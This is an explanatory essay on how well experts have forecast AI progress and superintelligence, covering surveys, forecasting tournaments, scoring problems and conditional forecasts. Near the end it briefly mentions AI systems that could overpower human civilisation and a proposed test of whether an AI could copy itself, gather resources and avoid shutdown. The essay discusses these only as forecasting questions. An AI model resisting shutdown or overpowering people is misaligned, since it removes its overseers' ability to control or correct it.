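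The result also depends on the chances in the first table. If a superintelligence had only a 40% chance of achieving the feat with large headroom, instead of 70%, the first observer would end at 20% instead of 31%. The set-up could also be wrong, for example because the pass rate depends more on how companies run trials than on which drugs they choose. If the observer gives this a 20% chance, and the feat a 10% chance in that case, the faulty-argument formula lowers the 31% only to 27%, because the original estimate wasn't extreme.

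Independent results would bring the three people's credences closer together. After four successes in new tests with different data and drugs, the sceptic's credence would rise from 2% to 56% and the optimist's from 39% to 67%.

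## What forecasters have predicted and how they have scored

Researchers can also ask people who know the field for their probabilities. Survey answers usually come without their reasoning, unlike Davidson's priors, which follow from stated assumptions. But surveys have been running long enough that we can check some early answers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The table gives the median answers.

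| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups. People who attend conferences on general AI, who tend to believe in it already, gave 42% of the replies.

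Sceptics may also have been less likely to respond. Only 31% of those invited replied, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents were more sceptical. They say they wanted to find out what experts thought, and that nobody should treat the results as well-founded predictions.

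AI Impacts has asked a similar question in much larger surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues, 282 of whom answered the question about superintelligence. Their median probability of superintelligence was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 60% within 30 years. Earlier AI Impacts surveys found the same two-year median in 2016 and the same 30-year median in 2022.

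AI Impacts and Müller and Bostrom asked about different things, so the apparent stability of these numbers may be misleading. For AI Impacts, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which was matching a typical human in most professions. AI Impacts then asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", which it explains can mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Machines that did every job slightly better than people at a thousandth of the cost would qualify. A respondent could therefore answer 60% because they expected prices to fall, without expecting any machine to far surpass the best human thinking.

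The 2023 survey also asked how such machines would affect technological progress. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technology would start improving dramatically faster (by a factor of ten, for example) within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Different people answered this question and the one about vastly better machines, so the comparison is rough, but respondents seem to have found a great acceleration more likely than vastly better machines. These views are compatible, because a very large number of cheap machines could speed up research even if each was only a little better than a good scientist.

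The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 researchers in the analysis put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. They put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every occupation only by 2098. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together. They are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why. With a gap that large, the difference between 60% and 75% for superintelligence doesn't mean much.

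Analysts also have to use judgement when they combine the answers, first in fitting a probability curve to each person's replies and then in merging the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Response rates were low, at 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was skewed towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replies that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. Her team found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but that seniority made little difference to how many feared an extremely bad outcome. This comparison is reassuring about the answers on fear of AI, but it doesn't test whether the answers about superintelligence were skewed.

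### What months of argument changed

People answer a survey in minutes, so they might give better answers after hearing from people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. They could win money for accurate short-term forecasts and for writing persuasive explanations.

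After four months of debate, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups' estimates were hardly closer than when they began.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people and more time for each disagreement. Their project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on it. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much towards the other.

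Rosenberg and colleagues found that the disagreement seemed to come from expectations about the longer term and from general outlook, such as how far to trust a chain of argument about something that has never happened. They found little sign that people had failed to engage with each other's arguments, or that the two sides expected very different things to happen before 2030. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, so much of the dispute was about how fast things would change.

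Both groups gave about a 90% chance that machines would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They therefore largely agree about what machines will be able to do, although their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### The record on AI progress

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across all the short-term results, the institute found no relation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction, so we can't use these results to decide which side to trust about 2100.

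The institute now runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public every month. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, scored its forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems, would be 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. The best score reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters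 underestimated progress more than the experts did. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected machines to solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Assuming the same chance every year, the median forecast implies a probability of about 4% for success that early. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

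Several errors in the same direction suggest a bias, but these errors may not be independent. The panel's misses on programming, mathematics and time horizons could all come from one mistake about the speed of AI progress.

Todd's explanation of his errors fits this. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to think in multiples, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when, on the tests he was forecasting, it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

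In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues about when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 17% expected it within 20 years, which proved too early. Opinion was more pessimistic by 2006, when 123 people voted on a similar question at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of these, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the 352 experts who answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016 with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did.

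Forecasts have been both too early and too late, so no simple correction is reliable. Someone who added 30 years to every forecast because of Michie's poll would have done even worse than the researchers of 2024.

### Forecasts over decades

Most evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Longer records are rare because they require clear written predictions that someone checks decades later.

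In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) asked specialists and non-specialists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate about nuclear weapons but not about borders. So expertise can improve some forecasts over decades, but the nuclear questions were favourable ones because countries rarely acquire these weapons, take years to do it, and history offers many similar cases. A superintelligence might change things quickly and has no close precedent. Machines may eventually forecast further ahead than people (one has already won a Metaculus Cup), but they would have no more past cases to learn from than people do.

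### Whether the errors carry over

Most of these forecasts were about how soon machines would reach the level of skilled people. What a mind could do far beyond that level is partly a different question. An underestimate of the speed of progress is little evidence about how much room for improvement a task has, and no evidence about how much of the uncertainty is irreducible.

The mathematical results are an exception, because no person had solved the open problems before. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. This is some evidence that people who underestimate machines below the level of the best humans will also underestimate them above it, at least where a computer can check the answer.

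The panel was fairly accurate about how much AI would change the world, though it was badly wrong about how well AI would do on tests. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. They expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%, a far smaller miss than the one on programming. A claim that a superintelligence would cure ageing depends on both what AI can do and how much that changes the world, so it would be a mistake to raise every such forecast just because test scores were higher than predicted.

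### Why the most important forecasts may never get a score

Müller and Bostrom's respondents estimated the probability that superintelligence would emerge within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI arrives in 2042, the median date in the latest survey, nobody can score that answer until 2072, after people have made the decisions it might have informed.

Some forecasters expect very rapid change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several such forecasts from November 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and that the resulting systems could very easily overpower human civilisation. Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, also reports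 experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. These forecasts have dates, but if Cotra's description is correct, people would find out at about the time they could no longer act on it.

On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can't check the figure. Even if the figure is right, it is better evidence of when machines will pass the human maximum than of how far they will go beyond it.

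Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if people survive. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If people survive, his squared error will be 0.25, while that of a forecaster who said 0.12% will be almost zero. Any scores we can calculate will therefore favour the lower forecast, even if the higher one was better reasoned.

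Scoring a forecast also requires someone to decide whether the event has happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, 4% thought it was impossible, and about 6% thought that superintelligence already existed.

A forecasting question can let a panel decide whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median forecast of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it does. That question has a clear answer, but the answer depends on the panel's opinion. Panellists could agree years after AGI first existed, or agree only because the definition had changed.

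### Substitutes for a score

If nobody can score the main forecast, forecasters can ask intermediate questions that resolve sooner and should change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues' project mainly looked for good ones. One of the best was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer would close the gap between the two sides by about one percentage point out of 20. If every question closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the gap would take about 14 questions.

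Part of the difficulty comes from conservation of expected evidence, which means that neither side can expect its own probability estimate to rise or fall on average. Each side therefore expects the gap to close mainly because the other will change its mind. The questions whose answers would most persuade both sides also tend to take the longest to resolve.

Decomposition splits a forecast into steps that people can judge separately. A cure for ageing within ten years of a superintelligence might require that a cure is possible, that existing data are enough to find it, that the machine tries, that regulators allow trials and that the trials finish in time. Forecasters can estimate the fourth step from the record of other drugs and the fifth from past trials. But small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the overall chance. If each of the five steps has a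 70% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 17%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%.

A list of steps also describes only one route. If a second, independent route also had a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 55%. Nobody can list all of a superintelligence's options, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route may greatly underestimate the chance of success. Whether a much better mind could find the cure matters most here, and it is still the only step without a track record.

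Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts asked for **conditional forecasts** about superintelligence. Respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and asked what would follow. People who disagree about when HLMI will arrive can still compare their views on what comes afterwards. But nobody can score these forecasts unless HLMI arrives, and the way it arrives can change what follows.

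Suppose a respondent thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that HLMI will arrive eventually in either case. If progress is fast, the respondent sees a 90% chance that HLMI arrives by 2035 and a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within two years of HLMI. If progress is slow, those chances are 10% and 2%. The respondent should then put the overall chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI at 16%. But if HLMI does arrive by 2035, progress was probably fast, and the respondent should raise that estimate to 27%. The 16% recorded in a survey would then be out of date.
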